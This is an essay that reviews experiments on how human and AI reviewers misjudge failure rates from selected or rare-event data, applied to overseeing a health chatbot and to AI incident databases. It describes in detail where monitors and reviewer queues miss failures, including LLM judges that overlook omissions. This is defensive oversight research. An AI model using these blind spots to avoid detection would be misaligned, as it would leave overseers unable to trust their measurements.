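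*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) also found selection neglect among participants who had a full description of the process. In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, 192 people decided whether to invest in projects. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22, but investors could see only one die. They could also consult a database of earlier projects. For one group, the database covered every project. For another, it covered only the projects that other participants, who had seen a different die, had chosen to fund. A risk-neutral investor who calculated the odds correctly would invest only on a 9 or a 10, which is 20% of the time. In the last five rounds, people with the complete database invested 28% of the time, and people with the selected one invested 36% of the time.

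Here selection made people too optimistic, because the database left out projects that had looked bad. When a computer player that funded only successful projects replaced one member of each group, the human players invested even more often, about 42% of the time. A better monitor could mislead an overseer in the same way, because a queue with fewer false alarms makes the chatbot look worse to anyone who assumes the queue is representative.

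Barron and colleagues repeated the test online with 1,000 people who made the investment decision only once. Their choices closely matched those they made in a lottery with the odds suggested by the selected data, and differed from those they made in a lottery with the true odds. Neglect was weaker, though still substantial, when success depended on two dice instead of three.

These results affect how a company should label the reports it gives an overseer. If the label says only "This queue contains only flagged conversations", she is like the Valencia students who knew that something was missing but couldn't work out what. A note that the monitor scanned 1,000,000 conversations and catches about 60% of failures would be more useful, because she could then estimate the total number of failures herself. Enke's hint worked for people who already had all the information they needed to make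 the correction, so a similar reminder may help an overseer much less without these figures.

### Police captains and reported crime

*Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment with 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia, held at their training school in Bogotá in September 2025. The captains had 14 years of service on average. Captains typically run police stations and decide where to send patrols based on reported crime, so they work with incomplete reports every day and may have little in common with the students in urn experiments.

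Each captain saw pairs of fictitious neighbourhoods, had to say which had more crime, and earned five dollars if a randomly chosen answer was right. The screen showed the number of crimes reported in each neighbourhood and the share of crimes that residents report. Suppose one neighbourhood has 120 reports and a reporting rate of 75%, while another has 100 reports and a rate of 50%. Dividing reports by the rate gives 160 crimes in the first and 200 in the second, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime. The numbers contained no random noise, so this calculation always gave the right answer. Captains had a minute for each decision and an on-screen calculator.

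Captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time, worse than chance, when they had to adjust for reporting rates to get the right answer. Accuracy in these harder cases did not improve when the gap in crime was larger, so the mistakes were not limited to neighbourhoods with similar crime levels. Captains who had answered every question about the instructions correctly made the same kind of error.

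Of the selection experiments, this one is closest to the regulator's work, because she may also have to compare products whose users report failures at different rates.

The experiment also suggests that a clear rule and an easy correction may not be enough. The captains knew the rule and needed only two divisions to make the correction. González and colleagues think many of them misunderstood what reported crime measures. When the captains could choose one extra fact to see beside the report counts, 36% chose something other than the reporting rate, such as average age or unemployment. Removing those distracting facts from later screens didn't improve accuracy. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), reports that 30% of the captains never corrected for reporting rates, 20% always did and half did so only some of the time.

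Captains who thought real crime reports were unreliable showed little or no neglect, while the most trusting group lost 49 percentage points of accuracy when they had to adjust. Captains who used the calculator also did much better. Both comparisons are only suggestive, because the captains chose whether to use the calculator and answered the questions about reliability after the experiment, which could have influenced their opinions.

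González and colleagues also gave some captains advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting rates. The captains were told what the algorithm did, but its advice did not improve their decisions overall in the harder cases. Captains who had shown the most neglect earlier overrode the advice in more than two thirds of those cases. Similar captains overrode an algorithm that recommended the neighbourhood with more reports only about a fifth of the time. The screen highlighted the recommended neighbourhood but did not display corrected crime figures, so it is unclear whether captains would have accepted the correction if they had seen the calculation.

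In one randomly assigned condition, unlike the rest of the experiment, a captain's answers affected the data that came next. If a captain predicted more crime in a city, that city's reporting rate rose by 15 percentage points in the next decision. The same thing can happen in police work when patrols go where officers expect crime and so notice more of it. Captains in this condition became more likely to repeat their previous prediction than to switch cities.

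The pattern was strongest when one city also had higher reporting rates from the start. Of the captains who faced both feedback and unequal reporting rates, 37% named the same city six times in a row. Since the two cities had the same amount of crime on average, the same city would have been the right answer all six times only about 3% of the time. The evidence that feedback alone produced such long runs is weaker (p = 0.065).

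An AI company could create a similar loop. Suppose its safety lead suspects that one product is riskier than the others and assigns it more reviewers. The extra reviewers find more failures, which may persuade her to move even more reviewers to that product.

### Ignoring how common something is

In selection neglect, people misjudge a population because of how they got their sample. Base-rate neglect can occur even when people are told the correct rate for the whole population. Kahneman and Tversky made this error famous in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 engineers and lawyers and written short descriptions of them. They told one group that 70 of the 100 were engineers and the other group that 30 were. Participants then read a description and estimated the chance that the man described was an engineer.

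The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Even when a description contained nothing relevant to either profession, both tended to say about 50%, though the best answers were 70% in one group and 30% in the other. Participants who had no description used the base rate correctly, so even an irrelevant description was enough to make people stop using it.

Doctors make a version of this error with medical tests. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease.

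If the test catches every case, testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95%, which someone would get by subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% and treating the result as the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. The question did not give the share of sick people the test catches, so a careful reader had to assume one, but no plausible figure makes 95% correct. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked almost the same question, and 14 of 61 respondents answered correctly.

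An overseer reviewing a queue of flagged outputs could make the same mistake as the doctors. If she heard only that the monitor in the million-conversation example had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, she might well assume that nearly every flag was real, when only about one in nine was.

Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that psychologists had exaggerated people's neglect of base rates. After reviewing the research, he concluded that people seldom ignore base rates completely and that the weight they give them depends on the task. People tend to give base rates more weight when they have learned them through direct experience or when they judge several cases with different base rates. Koehler also questioned whether the textbook answer is always the right standard, since base rates outside the laboratory are often unreliable, out of date or drawn from the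 wrong group.

The second objection is partly right about AI oversight. A reviewer judging a long conversation about medication could start from the failure rate for all conversations, for health conversations or for long ones. If the company updated the chatbot last week, last month's rate may no longer apply. Giving less weight to a doubtful base rate can be sensible, but that does not justify the doctors' answer of 95%, because their question supplied the rate and gave them no reason to doubt it.

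### Whole numbers instead of percentages

People do better on these problems when they see *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases from one population. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) with several problems, including one about breast cancer screening. In percentages, 1% of women have the disease, 80% of those with it test positive, and 9.6% of those without it also test positive. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have the disease, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have the disease, or about 8%.

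Counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. The reader can add 8 and 95 without first multiplying each percentage by the size of its group. Across 15 such problems, students reached the correct answer by correct reasoning 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), the same researchers gave medical problems to 48 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 10% with percentages to 46% with counts.

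Later results were less impressive. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. On average, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people still got the answer wrong with either format. Diagrams helped with both formats, as did shorter versions that gave readers the combined counts they needed, such as 8 women with cancer among 103 positive results.

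A company could therefore tell an overseer that "the monitor flagged 1,120 conversations, of which 120 were failures" instead of giving percentages. Many people make mistakes even with counts, so it would be safer to add that about one in nine flagged conversations was a failure. But a company can report these figures only if its reviewers record the cases they dismiss.

### Trust after seeing a system make mistakes

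In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people react to a computer's mistakes. In one experiment, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They could base their bonus on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts next to the actual results.

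People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In related experiments, participants were less likely to choose a model after watching it outperform a human forecaster. They apparently lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. By contrast, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people who had no feedback on accuracy usually gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

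The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw good forecasts as well as bad ones, so selective reporting cannot explain their reaction. They seem to have judged a fairly complete record too harshly. An overseer who sees only failures could form an even worse opinion of the system, because she may judge the failures too harshly and also has no successes to weigh against them. Still, the experiments used simple forecasting models and measured whether people would rely on them, and someone can refuse to use a system while knowing exactly how often it fails.

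None of the experiments described here asked people to estimate an AI system's failure rate from its failures alone, and none tested professional AI safety reviewers. The selection experiments give good reason to expect errors, since they found selection neglect in several different tasks and among experienced professionals, but they are a poor guide to the size of those errors. Extrapolating literally from a list of fifty incidents would imply that the chatbot fails every time, which no reader will believe. Readers must base their estimates on something else, perhaps the length of the list or how alarming the cases are. The urn experiment can't show which, because it always displayed a few blue balls.

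Real overseers also have advantages the participants lacked. They can take longer than a minute, consult a statistician and ask the company for more data. But the participants who failed to correct for a known reporting rate had been told what it was. The regulator would usually have to estimate hers, and could get it wrong even if she always remembered the missing cases.

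## Experiments on reviewers when failures are rare or common

The regulator's calculations so far start from a count of confirmed failures and assume that reviewers label every case correctly. But reviewers make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends partly on how many failures they expect to see. A reviewer may label a borderline conversation a failure when half her cases are failures, but pass the same conversation when almost none are. Most of the evidence for this comes from people examining medical images, luggage and coloured dots, not AI outputs.

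### Why people miss rare targets

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare and to raise more false alarms when they are common. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

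Experts seem to make the same error at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. Spreading them over nine months kept cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session.

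The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work, but 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the cases were cancers. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work. The radiologists also knew that the session was a test, but Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because patients who seemed real should have motivated the radiologists more.

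When targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists distinguish *sensitivity* (how well someone can tell targets from everything else) from the *criterion* (how much evidence they need before saying yes). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people's criteria much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.8) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

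A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Take a reviewer who misses 16% of failures and wrongly labels 16% of harmless conversations as failures. If she demands more evidence before labeling a conversation a failure, but is equally good at telling the two apart, she might miss 42% and wrongly label 4%. In 1,000 conversations with 100 failures, she would then make about 78 mistakes instead of 160. This is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but a bad change if each missed failure could poison somebody.

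Lapses of attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and concluded, in the words of their title, that *low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

People can also miss a rare kind of target while finding plenty of others. In a game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer who mostly sees insults might miss a rare conversation in which an AI system recommends a dangerous dose.

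### Why rare things can seem to be everywhere

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports what looks like the opposite effect. People viewed 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. This is *category widening*, in which people count more things as examples of a category as its examples become rarer.

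One of the seven experiments resembles the work of an AI reviewer. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it was a remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals they would have approved at the start. Students who saw a stable mix did not become stricter.

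Category widening is hard to prevent. In the dot experiments, it persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and paid them for consistency.

The direction of the effect seems to depend partly on feedback. Someone who searches for rare targets and learns the right answer each time is repeatedly told that there was nothing to find, and comes to expect nothing. Without feedback, a person who keeps answering "no" may start to wonder whether she is being too strict. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "no" in studies with feedback after every case than in studies without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022) tested a large group of online volunteers on images of skin lesions. Rare targets made the volunteers less willing to report a target only if they received feedback. Without feedback, they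 shifted slightly the other way, but the change was not statistically reliable.

The Boston radiologists missed more of the planted cancers when cancers were rare, even though they weren't told which ones they had missed. They already knew from their work that few mammograms show cancer. A reviewer who knows she is reading a chatbot's ordinary traffic could likewise expect few failures. Category widening may therefore not be the greater danger for reviewers of AI conversations, even though they often have no answer key.

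### Majority votes on blood cells

Companies often ask several people to label the same case and take the majority answer. This works if reviewers are usually right and make different mistakes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show how majority voting can fail when targets are rare.

Researchers reanalysed an experiment in which students at Vanderbilt University classified images of white blood cells as blasts, which are cancerous, or as other cells. Before each block of images, the students learned what share would be blasts. They received feedback only during practice. When 10% of the images were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking the majority of seven answers raised the miss rate further. In blocks with 90% blasts, majority votes increased false alarms instead. In a version with 25%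 blasts, voting reduced misses as intended.

The reason is easiest to see with three votes. Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer recognises a particular failure, and suppose that the three reviewers decide independently. The majority is correct if all three recognise the failure or if exactly two do:

P(majority correct) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Chance that one reviewer misses the failure | Chance that the majority of three misses it |
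|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% |

When a single reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, each extra vote makes the group worse. At 51.1% the change is small, but an average can hide large differences between cases. If reviewers catch 90% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones, a majority vote of three will catch 97% of blatant failures and only 10% of subtle ones. An overseer could easily mistake more agreement among her reviewers for greater accuracy.

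### A field experiment with feedback

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. A third of the images were feedback items. The app revealed the correct answer after each response to these items and ranked users by their performance on them. The remaining images needed labels, and 20% of them were blasts in every version of the experiment.

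The researchers varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the feedback items, and whether users answered with a yes or no or with a probability. With 20% blasts, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. With 50% blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together.

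Feedback may not fully explain the result. Feedback items were a third of everything users saw, so the balanced version also raised the overall share of blasts from 20% to 30%. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the answers from the effect of seeing more blasts.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individuals but helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers. Suppose four reviewers think a conversation is 80% likely to be a failure and five think it is 40% likely. The conversation would pass a majority vote by five to four, but the average answer is about 58%, so a cut-off of 50% would label it a failure.

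People's probabilities may still be consistently too low or too high. *Recalibration* adjusts them by comparing earlier answers with known results. Epping and colleagues used a formula that turns an original probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

The expression on each side is based on the logarithm of the odds. Changing β moves all the answers up or down, while changing α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers estimated both values from the feedback items, first for each user and then for the combined answers of nine users. These are the results when 20% of the feedback items were blasts:

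| Type of answer | Individual misses | Individual false alarms | Misses by groups of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% |
| Probability | 35–40% | 10–15% | Much lower than with yes or no |
| Probability, recalibrated for each user | 58% | About 3% | About 55% |
| Probability, recalibrated for each user and then for the group | – | – | About 9% |

The final version produced false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells, so it did not catch more blasts merely by labelling everything a blast.

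Recalibrating individuals alone made misses much worse. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 images would have seen about 67 feedback items, of which only about 13 were blasts. Epping and colleagues warn that a correction based on so few cases can be unstable and go too far when targets are rare.

Averaging probably added to the problem. When only 20% of cells are blasts, an unsure but well-calibrated user should often answer below 50%, even if a cell looks suspicious. The average of nine such answers is also below 50%, even though nine people sharing a suspicion is stronger evidence than one person having it. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with average answers between 29% and 43% were blasts. A cut-off of 50% would have labelled all these images harmless. The group correction raised such averages. With α at 1, for example, a β of 1.67 would turn 36% into 75%.

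Biased labels can also affect automated monitors. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the different sets of labels. Users with 20% feedback had missed 28% of the blasts in their yes-or-no labels, and classifiers trained on those labels missed 24% of the blasts in new images. A company that trains its monitor on its reviewers' decisions may therefore teach it to miss many of the same failures.

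Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one with the same mix as real traffic to measure accuracy, and another that can contain more failures to give reviewers feedback. Earlier research offers some support for the second set. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and the only one that worked was short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). The bursts also increased false alarms.

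False alarms could be a serious problem in AI review. The chatbot in the earlier example failed in one conversation in 5,000, so a random audit of 10,000 conversations would contain about two failures. If balanced feedback raised the reviewers' false-positive rate by one percentage point, they would wrongly label about 100 more of those conversations as failures.

### Comparing a flagged queue with a random audit

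Suppose a safety lead compares the failures in her flagged-output queue, where half the conversations are failures, with those in a random audit, where almost none are. Even if the same people review both, their labels may not mean the same thing.

The prevalence effect would make reviewers more willing to label a borderline conversation a failure in the queue and more willing to pass it in the audit. Category widening would have the opposite effect. After hundreds of harmless conversations, a slightly careless answer about vitamins might look dangerous. The safety lead could not tell from the labels alone which effect was stronger. Reviewers who move between the two tasks may also carry over their expectations. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who had seen few targets and received feedback remained more cautious in the next block.

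The same effects can distort trends. Suppose an update reduces the failures in a queue of 1,000 conversations from 200 to 50, a fall of 75%. If reviewers catch 80% of failures before the update and 60% afterwards, confirmed failures will fall from 160 to 30, or by 81%, which exaggerates the improvement. If they keep catching 80% but begin to count 40 harmless conversations as failures, confirmed failures will fall from 160 to 80, or by only 50%, which understates the improvement.

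We can't infer from blood-cell images how large either effect would be for long transcripts. Each image contains one cell, and specialists had already determined the correct answer. A transcript may contain thousands of words and one dangerous sentence, which a reviewer can miss because she skimmed it, stopped reading too early or didn't know the safe dose. Careful reviewers may also disagree about whether an answer broke the rules, and no laboratory test can settle the question. Even the written proposals in Levari and colleagues' experiment averaged only 25 words. Epping and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence may have different effects in content moderation and in tasks with more than two labels.

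The safety lead can test her own reviewers by putting the same transcripts, whose labels experts have already agreed on, into both the queue and the audit. If reviewers label them differently in the two places, the counts are not directly comparable. Evans and colleagues similarly suggested using their planted mammograms as a routine check on the quality of screening. Planting cases may be better for measuring misses than for preventing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

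### Errors planted in AI-written text

Some researchers have tested reviewers on text instead of images, often in medicine, where AI systems now draft many clinical notes. *For the record* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the paper, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

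*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. This comparison between types of error does not show whether physicians would catch a smaller share of errors if errors became rare.

Fox and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which companies increasingly use to check the output of other AI systems. They created 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The reviewers also saw a transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, the reviewers gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered information, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

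The AI reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version still found only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of clean notes. This weakness would matter for the health chatbot, because leaving out a warning can make an answer dangerous. If a company replaces its human reviewers with a model, a fall in confirmed failures may partly reflect a change in which failures the company can detect.

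How often errors appear also matters in a planted-error test. If a company plants an error in every second conversation, its reviewers will be in much the same position as the radiologists in the test session, who missed 12% of cancers instead of 30%. The company could overestimate their recall in ordinary work. Planting failures at close to their natural rate would be more realistic, but it takes far more reading. To encounter 50 planted failures, reviewers would have to read 5,000 conversations at a rate of one failure per 100, or 250,000 at the chatbot's true rate of one in 5,000.

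## Incident reports compared with fuller records

A safety lead can test her reviewers by planting failures, but a regulator who works from published reports has to compare those reports with a second record of the same kind of event, one that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report it. Such records are rare for AI, and the most useful one so far concerns self-driving cars in California. Hospitals and airlines have made similar comparisons for much longer.

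### Self-driving cars in California

Any company that tests autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and the miles its cars drove autonomously every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database. The results are unflattering to the database, and they are easier to believe because its founder, Sean McGregor, is one of the researchers.

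Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who had only the database could have worked out what the mandatory reports show. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, covered by 565 media reports. The comparison starts in January 2019. They give its length as 85 months, although their stated dates cover only 74.

The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), so the number of collisions accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the number of incidents. Because press coverage takes time, the researchers also shifted the two series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was highest when incidents lagged collisions by two months, but it was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

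A low correlation doesn't prove that journalists pick unrepresentative crashes, because even a fair sample looks erratic when it is small. Suppose every collision has the same chance *p* of entering a database. If collisions average *m* a month and have a variance of *V*, the expected correlation is:

r = √(pV ÷ (pV + (1 − p)m))

With 10 collisions in an average month, a standard deviation of 5 (so *V* is 25) and an 8% chance that each collision gets an entry, the correlation would be about 0.42. Even a random sample of one collision in twelve would therefore track the monthly totals rather poorly. The observed correlation is lower still. With so few months, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.33. That whole range is below 0.42, so non-random selection probably reduced the correlation more than small numbers alone would have.

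The two records also cover different things. The DMV record covers collisions in one state, whether or not they were newsworthy. The database includes incidents from several jurisdictions, and its self-driving entries include a navigation app's role in a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. None of the 75 incidents has the top severity rating, even though some were fatal crashes. Abraham and colleagues suspect that the rating, which comes from a national-security classification, measures something other than physical harm.

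The researchers then sorted the months into six phases, modelled on the way public-health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A month's phase depends on how its count compares with the average and whether the recent trend is upward. Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to both records, and the labels agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, or about eight months. Cohen's kappa puts such results on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

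κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The phase definitions partly explain the low agreement. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so all of those months were labelled "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the DMV record received that label, so those 46 months could never match. (The paper gives the monthly range as 0 to 22, but also says that every month had at least one collision.) In the other 39 months, the labels agreed a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. That is better than the kappa indicates, but an overseer who relied on the database's labels would still have been wrong in two-thirds of those 39 months.

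Abraham and colleagues also used an algorithm to find changepoints, the dates when a series moves to a different average level. It found five in the DMV record and three in the database. Only February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both, and the later date is so close to the end of the series that only a few months of data support it.

The sources differ most sharply on Cruise, a robotaxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collision reports, which had numbered six to eight a month, fell to almost none. Incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone watching only the database would have seen nothing in the numbers to show that a whole fleet had stopped operating.

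The researchers checked 17 events in this way, including fatal crashes, new regulations and product launches. None was followed by a significant change in the database. Four of the nine events that should have raised the number of incidents were followed by a fall, and four of the eight that should have lowered it were followed by a rise.

### Flat counts and more miles

Incidents per mile fell while the monthly number of incidents stayed almost flat, though the evidence for that difference is less firm than the paper's wording implies. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period the mileage data cover, the companies' cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. That rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

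Over four years, that slope amounts to a fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, which means that if there were no real trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The data are compatible with a much faster fall or a modest rise. Abraham and colleagues take the result to suggest that more driving, rather than more danger, explains the number of incidents. They may well be right, but this test can't establish it.

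The rate also divides incidents from California and elsewhere by miles driven only in California. And if journalists had lost interest in robotaxi mishaps, incidents per mile would have fallen even if the driving had not improved. Dividing the DMV's collision count by its mileage total would avoid both problems.

Even the direction of the trend depends on how incidents are dated. Over the full series from 2014, a regression suited to small counts shows incidents rising by 44% roughly every three years (p = 0.007). When the researchers dated incidents by when they were reported instead of when they happened, the trend was downward. On average, reports came 170 days after the event. An overseer who receives a chart of incidents by month should therefore ask which date it uses.

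### What expert readers add

In a conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from reading the database than from the statistics, writing that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". To show this, they set the DMV data aside and read the database entries themselves. They concentrated on California and excluded Tesla because a human driver was supervising in those cases. They also assumed that a company's cars rarely become more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven.

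The three chosen turning points were Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that signalled a second large fleet, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. The first predates the comparison with the DMV, so the table sets only the other two beside the changepoints that the algorithm found.

| Changepoint in DMV collisions | Algorithm, using the database | Researchers, reading the database |
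|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | – | – |
| February 2021 | February 2021 | – |
| December 2021 | – | June 2022 |
| August 2023 | – | October 2023 |
| November 2024 | November 2024 | – |

The algorithm also found a changepoint in October 2022 that matches nothing in the DMV record. By this count, the algorithm matched two changepoints exactly, while the readers came within two months of one and within six months of another. But the readers identified and could explain the rise and fall of Cruise, which probably mattered most to regulators.

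This was a weak test, though, because the researchers read the entries themselves, without an independent panel, and knew the industry's history. Anyone who followed self-driving cars would remember, without opening the database, that Cruise stopped operating in late 2023. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much the researchers learned from the entries and how much they already knew. A fairer test would use specialists who didn't know when the fleets had grown or shrunk, have them mark the turning points before seeing any collision data, and count false alarms as well as hits.

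The assumption that cars never become more dangerous is a bigger problem for an overseer. It implies that more incidents must mean more driving, so a disastrous software update would be mistaken for an expansion of service. Abraham and colleagues accept that their interpretation detects changes in deployment, not in underlying risk, but the regulator with fifty reports about a health chatbot mainly wants to know about the risk.

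### Rising counts in the news

Most kinds of AI harm have no equivalent of the DMV's records, so overseers have to rely on counts of news stories. The OECD's news monitor had collected about 18,579 incidents and hazards by late October 2026. Such a total can grow faster because people use AI more, because AI fails more often, or because failures are more likely to be reported.

The OECD tries to adjust for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents by all the AI events its system finds in the news. In a conference presentation in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing but this ratio was stable. By October, it was describing incidents as a falling share of AI news.

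Suppose AI events in the news double from 10,000 to 20,000 a month and incidents double from 300 to 600, so the share stays at 3%. People may be using AI twice as much at the same risk. Or use may be unchanged, while failures have doubled and newspapers have separately doubled their coverage of product launches. An overseer therefore can't infer the risk of using AI from the share of AI news that is bad.

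Shares can also mislead when they describe types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as privacy, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes make up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking share. A theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase. If privacy incidents rise from 100 to 150 while deepfake incidents rise from 100 to 450, privacy falls from half of the total to a quarter.

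Even entries that the monitor classifies as incidents may involve no AI failure. Incidents dated October 22, 2026, included job cuts at Barclays, which the bank linked to AI, and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres.

The AI Incident Database has a different problem, because its growth partly reflects how hard its editors search. It gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that many of these were older events that earlier searches had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. A chart of incidents by date of entry would show that the editors added many reports that quarter, but it might show little about AI.

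Overseers and journalists still want firm conclusions. An earlier roundup on the database's blog stated that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study, although the source was an informal blog post.

Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, adjusting the counts for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. Their main analysis shows risk rising in March 2022 and staying high for 43 months. A more finely divided version shows it falling almost to its long-run average from February 2025. They also describe the recent period as "unmitigated", although it would have been "mitigated" under their original six-phase rules. They explain these choices and report the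 alternatives. The DMV's records could show which analysis of self-driving cars was closer to the truth, but no similar records exist for deepfakes.

### Hospital charts

In medicine, the fuller record is the patient's chart. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared chart reviews at three large US hospitals with the hospitals' own incident reports and with an automated search of discharge codes. It used a random sample of 795 adults who had stayed there in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an antidote or an order to stop a drug. When they found one, they investigated whether medical care had injured the patient, and a physician checked their conclusions.

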